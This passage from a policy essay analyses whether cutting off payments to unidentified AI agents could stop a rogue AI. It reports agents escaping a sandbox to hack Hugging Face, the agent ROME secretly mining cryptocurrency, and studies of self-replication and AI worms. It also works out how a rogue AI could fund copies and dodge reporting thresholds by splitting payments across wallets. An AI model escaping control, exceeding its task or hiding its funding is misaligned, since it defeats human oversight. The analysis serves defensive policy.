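| $100 | $120 | None, because the copy already fails |
| $1,000 | $20 | More than 97% |
| $1,000 | $120 | More than 83% |

The earnings are invented, but the costs are roughly realistic. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for a chip that can run a small AI model at $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A larger model it tested needed two chips of a more powerful type, at $120 to $192 a day for both. Qu and colleagues use a similar break-even condition but also count transaction fees, paid tools and failed attempts, so a real copy would need to earn somewhat more.

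Better AI would earn more, but its computing might also cost more. *Import AI 467* summarises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that a chip able to do a human software engineer's work should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the current price. If a copy's earnings and costs rose by the same proportion, the cut-off would still have to block the same share of its income. An AI would become harder to stop only if its earnings rose faster than its computing costs, perhaps because it made more from fraud than others renting the chips could make from honest work.

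A cut-off could achieve more if authorities were also finding and shutting down copies. Suppose setting up a new copy costs $150 and each copy runs for five days before someone shuts it down. In the $100 example, a copy clears $50 a day, so it can pay for one or two successors in that time. If the cut-off blocks half its income, it clears only $15 a day and saves $75 over the five days, half the cost of a successor, so the number of copies shrinks. With these numbers, blocking about 29% of income would stop the population from growing.

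Cutting off payments would be less effective against a rogue AI that had savings. At $20 a day per copy, a stolen $1 million would pay for 1,000 copies for 50 days, even if they earned nothing more. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that an AI let loose could imitate North Korea, which has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. Only a rule on spending would restrict the use of such savings.

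There is some evidence that AI could steal at a profit. In a simulation, the AI company Anthropic had two models search 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that can hold and move cryptocurrency. The models found two previously unknown flaws that would have been worth $3,694 to a thief. Running one of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476, so its profit would have been $218. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and models have become much better at hacking since, so the margin may now be wider.

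### What agents have earned so far

In controlled tests, AI models can handle many of the steps needed to support themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives them simplified tasks such as passing a financial firm's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. The best model in early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. AISI thought they were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

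That judgement may not hold for long. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR expected more robust "rogue deployments", meaning AI systems running without permission, to become substantially more plausible within months.

Real customers have been harder to win than simulated ones. In August 2026, a developer in Poland gave an agent a server and $21.50 in USDC and told it to pay for itself. A month later it had earned $1.11, according to Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, the developer's appeal for research funding. The server cost about $10 a day, so the agent covered less than half of 1% of its bill. Its work was not obviously bad, since it won two competitions for paid tasks, one against 128 people, but it never sold anything of its own.

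Another agent spent $2,370 and earned $50 in 79 days, according to samiopenlife's *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*. One publishing platform banned the agent and another suspended it, so it lost access to potential customers before any payment firm had to decide whether to serve it.

Asking openly for help has not worked much better. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the news site Futurism got more than a dozen emails in six weeks from AI agents asking for money. One agent, which used what looked like a picture of a child, had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20. Its service listing had received no orders in 26 days.

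The whole market for agents' services is small. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* found 96,056 services with measured use in the 30 days to 2 December 2026. Their work was worth $74,931 at list prices, an average of 78 cents per service, and actual receipts may have been lower. A rogue AI that captured all of this money could run about 125 copies of itself at $20 a day each.

Some results are more encouraging for the agents' owners. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is $29 a day, which would just cover a daily computing bill of $20 after a 30% loss to laundering. People whose agents earn much more may keep quiet to avoid attracting competitors.

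Still, most agents in these accounts would have gone out of business even without a payment cut-off. Blocking honest sales would therefore do little to stop rogue AI today, although it could matter more if agents got better at finding customers. For now, a cut-off that didn't cover fraud and theft would probably miss the most promising sources of income.

### An agent that stops when its money runs out

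The open-source project Automaton, which the developer Sigil Wen promoted in early 2026, runs AI agents that must earn money to keep operating. An agent creates its own cryptocurrency wallet and follows an initial instruction from the person who launched it. It then looks for work and pays for its own computing, according to Conway Research's *Automaton*, the project's documentation. When its balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper AI model and drops less important tasks. When the balance reaches zero, it stops. A successful agent can start a copy of itself by renting another server and putting money in a new wallet.

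The project's rules forbid agents to steal, deceive or harm anyone, even to survive. According to Bankless, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, nevertheless objected that such agents would weaken human oversight.

A payment cut-off should work unusually well on Automaton because its designers made it stop when it runs out of money. But switching to a cheaper model would make it harder to stop. If the agent could cut its computing costs from $20 to $5 a day and still earn $100, the cut-off would have to block more than 93% of its income instead of 71%, though a cheaper model would probably earn less.

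Wen said thousands of these agents were running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), but he was helping to pay for them. He said he loaded $1,000 of server credit at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and that he had reached the limits on his personal credit cards. He was vague about which agents made money and how.

So the project does not show that large numbers of agents can support themselves. It gives some support to Denton, since a bank could have stopped part of the experiment by declining Wen's cards. The person paying for Conway Cloud's servers had gone through identity checks, though its customers may not have.

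### Stolen computing

A rogue AI that runs on other people's machines does not have to pay for them. This makes c zero in the survival sum, so the AI can keep running even if the cut-off blocks everything it earns.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. It used an AI model that anyone can download and that fits on a single powerful chip. In 15 trials on an isolated network of 33 machines, the worm copied itself to an average of about 20 machines within a week. The machines it took over also ran the AI model, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing.

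Air and colleagues tested whether AI models could break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. A small downloadable model succeeded in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, but it installed another company's model because it had no access to a copy of itself. In another trial, the small model spread through a chain of four machines on three continents in less than three hours, without human help after the start.

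These results cast doubt on the assumption that an AI has to buy its computing, but the tests were easier than real attacks. Air and colleagues gave each target one simple weakness and no serious defences, and told the agent which machine to attack. They thought the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips. The most capable AI models may also need far more hardware than small ones, and a large theft of computing is harder to hide. A payment cut-off could therefore work better against a very large model than against a small one.

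Air and colleagues found that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a 2024 estimate that companies take a median of ten days to detect an intruder. At those speeds, an AI that could keep finding suitable targets would have time to move many times before the owner of the first hacked computer noticed and shut it down.

One agent has already diverted computing power without being told to. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team connected to the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME when the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, then matched the alerts to the agent's activity. The agent had used some of the chips to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks.

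The team did not report that the model had copied itself elsewhere, earned a particular sum or used the money to pay for computing, though Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* made the incident sound like an escape. The team thought the behaviour was a side effect of training that rewarded the agent for completing tasks. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI systems will try to support themselves.

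The case is better evidence of a gap in a payment cut-off, because a miner can receive new coins from the cryptocurrency network itself, so there is no customer whose payments a law could ban. A rule on spending could still make those coins less useful. In this case, however, ordinary network security caught the agent without any information about payments.

### Human fronts and victims who do not know

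Besides collecting money for a rogue AI as mules, people could act as its fronts by opening accounts or renting servers in their own names. Denton notes that in 2023, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-job site Taskrabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots. Qu and colleagues point to a newer website, RentAHuman, where AI agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world.

Fronts cost money, though. Suppose the copy that earns $100 a day loses half of its unblocked income to laundering and fronts, instead of 30% to laundering alone. Blocking 60% of its income would then be enough to stop it, down from 71%. Fronts also make deterrence useful again, because a person who knowingly acts as one can fear prison and find other work.

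Some people might pay a rogue AI without realising it was an AI. A ransom note with a bitcoin address can look the same whether a criminal or an AI system wrote it, so the victim has no reason to think that a rule about AI agents applies. A general ban on ransom payments would cover this case because it forbids the payment no matter who is behind the attack.

But a ransom ban that worked on human gangs might not work on a rogue AI. In the earlier example, gangs lose money once fewer than 5% of victims pay. An AI that needed only to cover its computing could keep running with a much smaller share of victims paying, if its attacks cost little. One $400,000 ransom, the recent median among Coveware's clients, would leave $280,000 after a 30% loss to laundering. At $20 a day per copy, that would keep 38 copies running for a year, even if no other victim paid.

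## Who would resist a ban on agent payments

A payment cut-off can do nothing to a rogue AI until a government adopts one, and the history of ransom bans suggests that this would be hard. The argument goes like this:

1. Victims resist ransom bans because they would lose a last resort, intermediaries because they could face liability or larger claims, and governments because they fear blame for the consequences.
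2. A ban on payments to or from unidentified AI agents would burden equivalent groups: the agents' customers and suppliers, payment firms, and governments.
3. So it would meet similar resistance.

The groups do match up fairly well. But the conclusion also requires them to have similar amounts to lose, and often they don't.

### Customers and suppliers

If a ban stops a hospital from paying for a decryption key, the hospital may have no other quick way to reopen. But a customer who can't legally buy a translation from an unidentified agent can usually buy one from an identified agent or a person, and loses only the difference in price or quality. AgentMarketIndex valued agents' services at $74,931 for the 30 days to early December 2026. If all those agents were unidentified and the alternatives cost 20% more, a ban would cost their customers a total of about $15,000 a month. The cost would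 rise if the market grew or if some services had no substitute.

These customers would also get little sympathy or press coverage, because they chose an anonymous seller to save a little money. Ransomware victims do not choose to deal with the gang, and their patients or employees may suffer too. The main exception is someone extorted by a rogue AI, who is in the same position as any other ransomware victim.

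Even people who oppose a ransom ban want fewer ransoms, whereas many companies want to do more business with agents. AI-driven traffic to American shopping sites rose 805% in the year to Black Friday 2025, and agents contributed to more than $22 billion of online sales worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *Bill to Regulate AI Agents Surfaces in US Senate*. Most of those shoppers probably paid with their own cards, so a cut-off would not affect them. But companies that hope to profit from agents may not trust a government to cut off only the anonymous ones.

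A ban on taking agents' money would hurt some suppliers more than a ban on paying agents would hurt customers. A company that sells data through x402 might have to turn away every customer who could not show who was responsible for the payment. If an identity check cost $1, it would not be worth checking a customer who spent 30 cents on ten files. The seller would need an intermediary to check each customer once on behalf of many sellers.

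These suppliers know the ban would affect them and can organise against it. Future ransomware victims don't know they will be attacked, so trade bodies have to speak for them. Customers who spend a few dollars on an agent's services are more likely to ignore a ban than to campaign against it. A legislature might therefore pass the ban easily but find that few people obey it.

### Payment firms

A ransom ban could leave insurers with larger claims for long shutdowns. Under a ban on agent payments, payment firms would worry more about who had to check the agents and who was liable when a check failed.

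Among stablecoin issuers, Circle probably has the most at stake. Almost all x402 payments use its USDC, and it plans to let agents earn money as well as spend it, according to PYMNTS's *Circle Wants AI Payments to Create an Entirely New Stablecoin Market*. But Circle is mostly counting on future demand. "That demand isn't here today," its chief financial officer, Jeremy Fox-Geen, said in American Banker's *Circle*.

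Circle presented its views to the House Financial Services Committee on 2 September 2026. In *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System*, its president, Tarbert (2026), described agents that pay within limits set by people. He said agent commerce "does not eliminate legal identity, human accountability, or supervision", and should not. He also accepted that tracing payments on a blockchain does not replace identifying customers. At the same hearing, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, said every agent operating in finance needed a legally traceable person behind it, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money*.

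Circle and at least one lawmaker broadly agree that somebody should be accountable for each agent. But a duty to refuse every wallet without a proven owner would cost Circle much more than agreeing with that principle, because anyone with a wallet can currently pay through x402.

Payment firms could also oppose a strict rule by adapting an argument Tarbert made for the GENIUS Act, a 2025 stablecoin law that takes effect by 18 January 2027. He told the committee that without American rules, agents might use offshore dollar stablecoins with weaker backing. They might do the same if American issuers had to turn them away. The argument resembles the warning that a ransom ban would drive payments underground, and it is plausible because software can easily hold more than one kind of token. But a rule that bound American sellers would apply whichever token the agent used.

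Regulators are already debating who should check the identities of stablecoin holders, since a stablecoin can pass through several wallets after its issuer sells it. Federal regulators want customer identification rules to cover exchanges and other firms that deal with these later holders, according to PYMNTS's *Stablecoin KYC Debate Moves to Exchanges and Wallets* (2026). That raises questions about when one firm may rely on another's checks and which is liable for a mistake.

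Suppose Alice buys $100 of USDC from an exchange and moves it to a self-custodied wallet that her agent controls. The agent pays a data seller, which converts the coins into dollars at a second exchange. The exchanges know who Alice and the seller are, but no firm checks who controls the agent's wallet. If Alice had sold the wallet's key to a stranger, neither exchange would know. Extending customer checks to every exchange would not solve this problem, so cutting off payments to agents would require going further than the rules that firms are debating now.

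Banks and card networks could gain from a cut-off because they already know who their customers are. A rule that made anonymous wallets harder to use would push agents towards cards and bank accounts. Some banks are also wary of agents. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan Chase, has barred outside agents from customers' accounts over concerns about identity and liability, according to *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026). Daodu also describes x401, a product from the identity company Proof that lets a website require evidence of who is behind an agent, based on a government ID and a biometric check.

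An identity company such as Proof can sell the credential that makes an agent's payment lawful, whereas no firm can sell a ransomware victim something that makes a banned ransom lawful. Payment firms would therefore probably disagree among themselves, mostly over who does the checking.

### Amazon's dispute with shopping agents

Some sellers already turn agents away, though no law requires it. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer wrote to Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. The letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), accused Perplexity of refusing to be open about its agents and told it to stop sending them into Amazon's store covertly.

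Perplexity's Comet assistant runs on the user's computer. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of Amazon's pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon sued under federal and California anti-hacking laws, and a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop the assistant from accessing Amazon's store while the case continued.

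The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026. It held that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers and that the assistant was only a tool, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose users to criminal charges. Opponents of ransom bans similarly object to criminalising victims, and they could raise the same objection to a cut-off that punished customers.

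The judges set no general rules for agents and left Amazon free to try other legal claims. They showed some sympathy for the technology. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out.

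Amazon then turned to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, which also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, an assistant Meta had launched that month. Amazon said Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could not see people's passwords or payment methods.

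Amazon's complaints differ from the worry about rogue AI. A Comet user shops with their own account and card, so a payment cut-off would not affect Comet. Amazon wants agents to reveal that they are software, and to decide whether to admit them. It also has commercial reasons for keeping them out. It told Business Insider that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, and PYMNTS reports that some technology companies fear losing advertising revenue if fewer people visit their sites. Amazon might well support a law that required agents to identify themselves, but be less keen on one that restricted whom it could sell to.

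The ruling gives little guidance about an agent acting on no one's instructions. The judges could call the assistant a tool because a user was instructing it, which would not be true of a rogue AI.

The case has also brought in groups that could oppose identity checks on privacy or open-access grounds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI supported Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. Identity checks could let companies link a person's purchases across many sellers, and could heavily burden volunteers who write free software. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*,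 wants agents to carry verifiable identities but warns that a few identity providers could become a cartel. She suggests simpler registration and exemptions for small developers. A rogue AI could try to pass as a small developer, so a generous exemption would weaken a cut-off.

### What governments have proposed

A minister who enforces a ransom ban may have to explain why a hospital is still shut. Cutting off payments to AI agents would seldom cause such visible harm, so fear of blame should matter less. Governments are more likely to hesitate because they do not want to slow a growing industry.

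At a G20 meeting in North Carolina in September 2026, the United States pressed other countries to avoid new AI rules, as Rozen and Whittington reported for Reuters. The G20 fully backed the proposed US framework, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, urged governments there to regulate "practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm. By that standard, regulating ransom payments is much easier to justify than regulating rogue AI, because ransom payments have financed real attacks for years.

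The American position was less settled at home than abroad. The White House had finished a framework for reviewing some advanced models before release but had not published it, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026).

Members of Congress cited an actual incident in support of three bills. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents it was testing had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents carried out the attack, according to a METR investigation described by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

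| Bill | What it would do | What it would mean for unidentified agents |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (Senate, July 2026) | Make large online platforms admit AI agents whose providers have registered with the Federal Trade Commission | Unregistered agents would get no right of access |
| AI Kill Switch Act (House, July 2026) | Let the Department of Homeland Security order major AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models | The company could stop a model on its own systems, but probably not a stolen copy elsewhere |
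| Stop Rogue AI Act (House, September 2026) | Have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for finding, identifying and controlling agents on an organisation's network | Organisations would find it easier to detect and block them |

None of these bills would ban paying an unidentified agent or accepting money from one. No other bill in Congress appears to do so, although a less prominent one could exist.

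Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act comes closest to the subject, but it mostly runs counter to a ban on agent payments. Its purpose, according to its official title, is to promote competition and reduce consumers' switching costs (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). Users could appoint an agent to shop for them, and a platform such as Amazon could not simply block it. In return, the agent's provider would have to protect the user's data, follow instructions and keep records that others could audit.

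The bill could still make a later cut-off easier to enforce, because NIST would have to find or develop ways to verify an agent's identity and its user's consent. But it does not settle when an agent's purchase legally binds the user, or who bears the loss if the agent buys the wrong thing. Suppliers would want both questions answered before accepting a duty to check an agent's authority.

The Stop Rogue AI Act relies mostly on voluntary standards. Only federal agencies and contractors would have to apply them when buying and using agents, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). The security company Palo Alto Networks and the web hosting company GoDaddy support the bill. NIST would have a year to write the standards, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*.

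Those standards would help a company monitor its own network but might not help a shop deal with a stranger's agent. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) points out that NIST has already started separate work on agents' identities but left agents from untrusted outside sources out of the first phase. A cut-off would have to deal with those outside agents.

The AI Kill Switch Act has the toughest penalties, up to $20 million a day for a company that ignores a shutdown order. But it would generally cover only systems built with more than $100 million of computing power, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. That would leave out the small downloadable models that have copied themselves between machines in tests.

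A payment rule might instead come from the Treasury. Sen. Mark Warner has asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to develop rules for AI agents in financial services (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Such rules would probably apply to banks and payment firms first.

The November 2026 elections improved the chances of AI legislation in general. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged strong AI laws much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign them. Neither analysis suggests that voters were asking for limits on agents' payments. Any of the three bills not passed by January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats led all three and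 Republicans co-sponsored the two House bills, so new versions seem likely.

### The argument that paying AIs could make them safer

Some researchers object to cutting off payments to AI systems because they think paying these systems makes them less dangerous. This objection has no counterpart in the ransom debate, since hardly anyone thinks the same of paying ransomware gangs.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) argues that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. It defends these rights as a way to protect humans, whether or not AIs have welfare of their own.

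Salib and Goldstein start with an AI whose goals conflict with ours. People may want to shut it down or retrain it, and it may want to disempower them first. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer peace. Promising peace would not solve the problem because neither side could trust the other to keep the promise. Salib and Goldstein think many small trades could help. If courts enforce the contracts, each side can safely make the next trade, and each would lose future profits by attacking.

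Suppose an AI could try to steal $10,000 with a 20% chance of success, and would lose its business whether or not it succeeded. The attempt is worth $2,000 on average. If the AI can earn and keep $50 a day from honest work, it makes that much in 40 days. An AI that expects to trade for years therefore has good reason not to steal, and a ban on paying it would remove that reason.

There are good replies to the argument that trade restrains an AI. Trade does so only while the AI expects to gain more from trading than from attacking, so the argument is weakest for an AI strong enough to win easily. Honest income can also make an AI more dangerous by paying for more copies of it. If computing costs $20 a day per copy, an income of $50 a day would support two copies and leave $10. And an AI might trade peacefully only until it had the means to attack.

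A cut-off need not rule out Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Companies hold property without being human, and governments know which companies exist. A government could likewise register certain AIs and let them own money, but ban payments to unregistered ones. It would then have to accept a registered AI as its own principal, which would be useful only if courts could take the AI's money or shut it down when it broke the law.

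*Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, 2025) makes a narrower proposal. It considers an AI that secretly pursues its own goals but is too weak to take over. The AI may gain little by waiting, because it may expect its developer to replace it with a newer model that has different goals. The developer could offer to pay it, perhaps years later, for revealing that it was misaligned or for doing honest work on AI safety. Such a deal could be good for both sides, because the information might be very valuable to the developer and the AI would have little chance of getting what it wants by other means.

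Such a deal would be hard to make because the AI could not easily tell whether the developer would pay, and the developer might be unable to check whether the AI had done its best work. Paying AIs to confess could also encourage well-behaved models to make false confessions. Paying an AI not to cause harm would create the same problem as paying a ransom, because it would give later AIs a reason to make threats.

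A ban on paying unidentified agents would probably allow these deals, because the developer knows which model it is paying and could have a trustee hold the money. A ban on AIs owning or benefiting from money would forbid the deals, so researchers who favour them would have much more reason to resist this broader ban. These researchers are few and have less political influence than payment firms, but they may know some of the officials and AI developers who would help write the rules.

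### How a serious incident might shift each group

Predicting how these groups would respond to a serious incident is a matter of judgement, and much depends on the kind of incident. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were models that OpenAI was testing, and payments do not seem to have mattered much, so it made sense for Congress to consider shutdown orders and agents' identities instead. Payments would get far more attention if a rogue AI rented servers with anonymous stablecoins and used them to shut down hospitals.

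| Group | Probable position now | Probable position after such an attack (a judgement) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' customers | Mostly indifferent | Willing to accept checks, but still careless about small purchases |
| Companies that rent out computing | Opposed to costly checks | Willing to identify customers, at least large ones |
| Sellers of cheap data | Opposed | Still opposed, unless someone else does the checking |
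| Stablecoin firms | In favour of accountability, wary of liability | Willing to block more wallets if the law protects them from lawsuits |
| Banks and card networks | Divided, with something to gain | Mostly in favour |
| Privacy and free-software groups | Opposed | Still opposed, with less influence |
| Congress | Interested in standards and shutdown powers | Willing to consider a limited ban |

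An attack that a rogue AI had paid for could shift opinion toward a payment ban more than any ransomware attack has. A bad ransomware attack strengthens the case for a ban, but it also creates a sympathetic victim who may want to pay. After the Colonial Pipeline attack and other serious incidents, Congress required reporting but left ransom payments legal. The rogue AI's attack would create many victims, but few of them would need to keep doing business with anonymous agents.

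This could change if agents become much more useful. The share of companies that pay ransoms has fallen, so a ransom ban would now take away an option that fewer companies use. Agent commerce may do the opposite, with more companies depending on small automatic purchases each year. A sudden cut-off could then interrupt work at companies that could not quickly prove who was responsible for their agents, and those companies would have a much better claim to an exemption than today's customers do.

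## Which rules on agent payments could be written

Each kind of ransom rule has an equivalent for payments involving AI agents, but lawmakers would also have to decide what people must find out before they pay or accept money.

| Ransom rule | Draft equivalent for agents | Who must obey | What they would have to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ban | No one may knowingly pay, or accept payment from, an unidentified AI agent. | Everyone | That the other party is an agent, and that no identifiable principal answers for it |
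| Ban on public bodies | A public body may not pay, or accept payment from, anyone whose principal it has not established. | Councils, hospitals, ministries | Who is behind each supplier and customer |
| Strict liability for intermediaries | An intermediary that processes a payment to or from an unidentified AI agent owes a penalty, whether or not it knew. | Facilitators, exchanges, stablecoin issuers | In practice, who controls each wallet |
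| Prior approval | No one may pay an unidentified AI agent, or accept payment from one, above $1,000 without official permission. | Anyone making or taking large payments | The same as under a general ban, but only for large payments |
| Reporting | A business that learns it has paid or been paid by an unidentified AI agent must report this within 72 hours. | Businesses above a certain size | Nothing before the payment |

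### Two kinds of ban

An agent could get around a general ban by posing as a person or naming a false principal. A customer who never asked who was being paid could claim not to know, and prosecutors would be unlikely to investigate a 26-cent purchase. The ban would work better against companies that openly sell server time to anonymous agents, because they could not plausibly claim ignorance.

Experience with ransomware suggests that general payment bans are hard to pass. Australia's government suggested criminalising ransom payments, then dropped the idea almost a year later in favour of a reporting duty, according to The Record's *Australia drops plans to ban ransomware payments in new national cyber strategy*. Customers of AI agents have less to lose from a ban than ransomware victims do, so a ban on paying agents might still pass.

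A ban on payments by public bodies alone would be easier to pass, and North Carolina and Florida have already passed such bans for ransoms. Public bodies usually know who their suppliers are, so the ban would require them to change little but would also take very little money away from a rogue AI. A council could still pay anonymous agents indirectly, by hiring a contractor that buys data from them. The main benefit might be that companies wanting public contracts would have to get credentials for their agents, and could then use those credentials with other customers.

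### Making intermediaries liable

Strict liability would fall on far fewer firms. Facilitators are the firms that submit x402 payments to the blockchain, and Ling and colleagues identified only 30 of them on Base. The largest handled 64% of payments there, and the largest on Solana handled 68%. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) found that only 7% of the 53,576 servers it observed used more than one facilitator. A rule binding a few facilitators would therefore cover most x402 payments.

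A facilitator earns little from each payment and may know nothing about the people behind it. If the authorities imposed a $1,000 penalty for one payment in 100,000, the expected penalty would be 1 cent per payment, almost four times what a facilitator spends on network fees, as estimated by Ling and colleagues. A careful facilitator would charge for the risk or refuse every wallet without a credential. American sanctions law puts similar pressure on firms that handle ransoms, but a ransom is large enough to pay for an investigation.

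Sellers could avoid the rule by using a facilitator abroad or submitting payments themselves. No official register of facilitators exists, so Ling and colleagues combined two unofficial lists. In the same 280 days, another 3.6 million transfers of the same technical form, worth $728 million, went through addresses on neither list. Many of these probably had nothing to do with x402, but a rogue AI could pay in the same way.

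A law that named x402 would also soon be out of date. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026) reported that four major standards for agent payments had appeared within a year. Lawmakers would do better to define intermediaries by what they do, such as submitting or settling payments for others.

### Permission for large payments

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, suggests requiring a person to approve agents' high-value or high-risk transactions. Payment firms and their customers would mainly do these checks themselves, but a government could require official permission instead.

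Ling and colleagues counted 57,356 transfers above $1,000 on Base that had the same technical form as x402 payments, or about 205 a day. They made up 0.04% of all transfers of that form but 89% of the money. Officials could probably review 205 payments a day, although most may not involve agents.

An agent could avoid needing permission for a $10,000 payment by splitting it into 11 smaller ones, for about 3 cents in network fees. A rogue AI that rented one chip for $20 a day would not need to split its payments. Requiring permission would matter more for an AI trying to spend a large stolen sum quickly, but only if officials added up the payments from each wallet.

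Experience with ransomware gives little support for requiring approval before payment. Britain proposed letting officials block ransoms before victims paid, then dropped the idea. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that waiting for a person's approval could leave a firm short of cash or undermine its protection against price changes. A customer buying a translation would probably go elsewhere rather than wait.

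### Reporting at scale

Australia's reporting duty would not work for agents without major changes, because it depends on the payer noticing an attack. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Ransomware payment reporting FAQ*, a business has to report only if a cyber incident affects it and it pays an extorter in response to a demand. Someone who buys data from an unidentified agent has usually suffered no incident and received no demand, so they would not have to report the payment.

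x402 payments are also far more numerous than reported ransom payments. Australian businesses filed 94 reports in eight months. Hodge counted 198.9 million x402 payments in about 16 months, or roughly a million for every Australian report over the same length of time. Australia's government assumed each report would take three hours. At that rate, reporting every x402 payment would take almost 600 million hours, or about 11 hours for each dollar paid.

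A threshold would cut the number of reports, but the right level is hard to find.

| Report payments above | Reports | Share of money covered |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | About 42 million | Not published |
| $1 | Not published | About 95% |
| $1,000 | 57,356, counting all Base transfers of the same technical form | 89% |

The top row uses figures from Keyrock, a cryptocurrency trading firm that worked with Coinbase and found that 76% of 176 million x402 payments were below 30 cents. Chainalysis's figures imply at most about half as many reports as the top row. The $1 row uses Chainalysis data from crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. The three rows cover different periods and sets of payments, so they give only a rough idea of each threshold's effect.

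A $1 reporting threshold would cover almost all the money but could still miss a rogue AI completely. An agent could earn $100 a day, enough to rent several cheap chips, by selling 1,000 files at 10 cents each, and none of those payments would be reportable. Hodge says that agents' payments fall below nearly every limit on value but exceed nearly every limit on the number of payments.

Bulk reporting would handle this better. Each facilitator could send a monthly list of the wallets that had received more than $600 that month, about what a copy of a rogue AI would need to buy $20 of computing a day. Ling and colleagues found that 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days went to only 116,781 wallets, and most of those wallets would probably fall below the threshold. Of the 624 addresses in Coinbase's catalogue of services that had ever received a payment, only 97 had received $100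 or more in total.

The agent earning $100 a day could stay off the list by splitting its income between six wallets. The list would also add little to what the authorities can already see on the blockchain, which shows every address and amount. To be useful, it would have to include information that only the facilitator or seller had, such as a customer's verified name or a buyer's complaint.

Even a small reporting cost could change the market. Payments on Base had their largest sustained fall when the main facilitator introduced a per-payment fee on 1 January 2026, although some operators were ending large campaigns at about the same time. Much of the lost traffic was probably operators paying themselves, so losing it did little harm. But a fee that discouraged such payments could also make an honest sale for a tenth of a cent unprofitable.

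### Mostly false alarms

Payment firms could instead try to recognise rogue payments and block them. Suppose agents make 200 million payments, of which 2,000 are rogue, and a filter catches 90% of the rogue payments but wrongly stops 0.1% of the rest.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue payments | 1,800 | 200 |
| Lawful payments | About 200,000 | About 199.8 million |

More than 99% of the blocks are mistakes. The filter rarely errs on any one payment, but lawful payments outnumber rogue ones by about 100,000 to one. For even half the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly stop at most about one lawful payment in 111,000.

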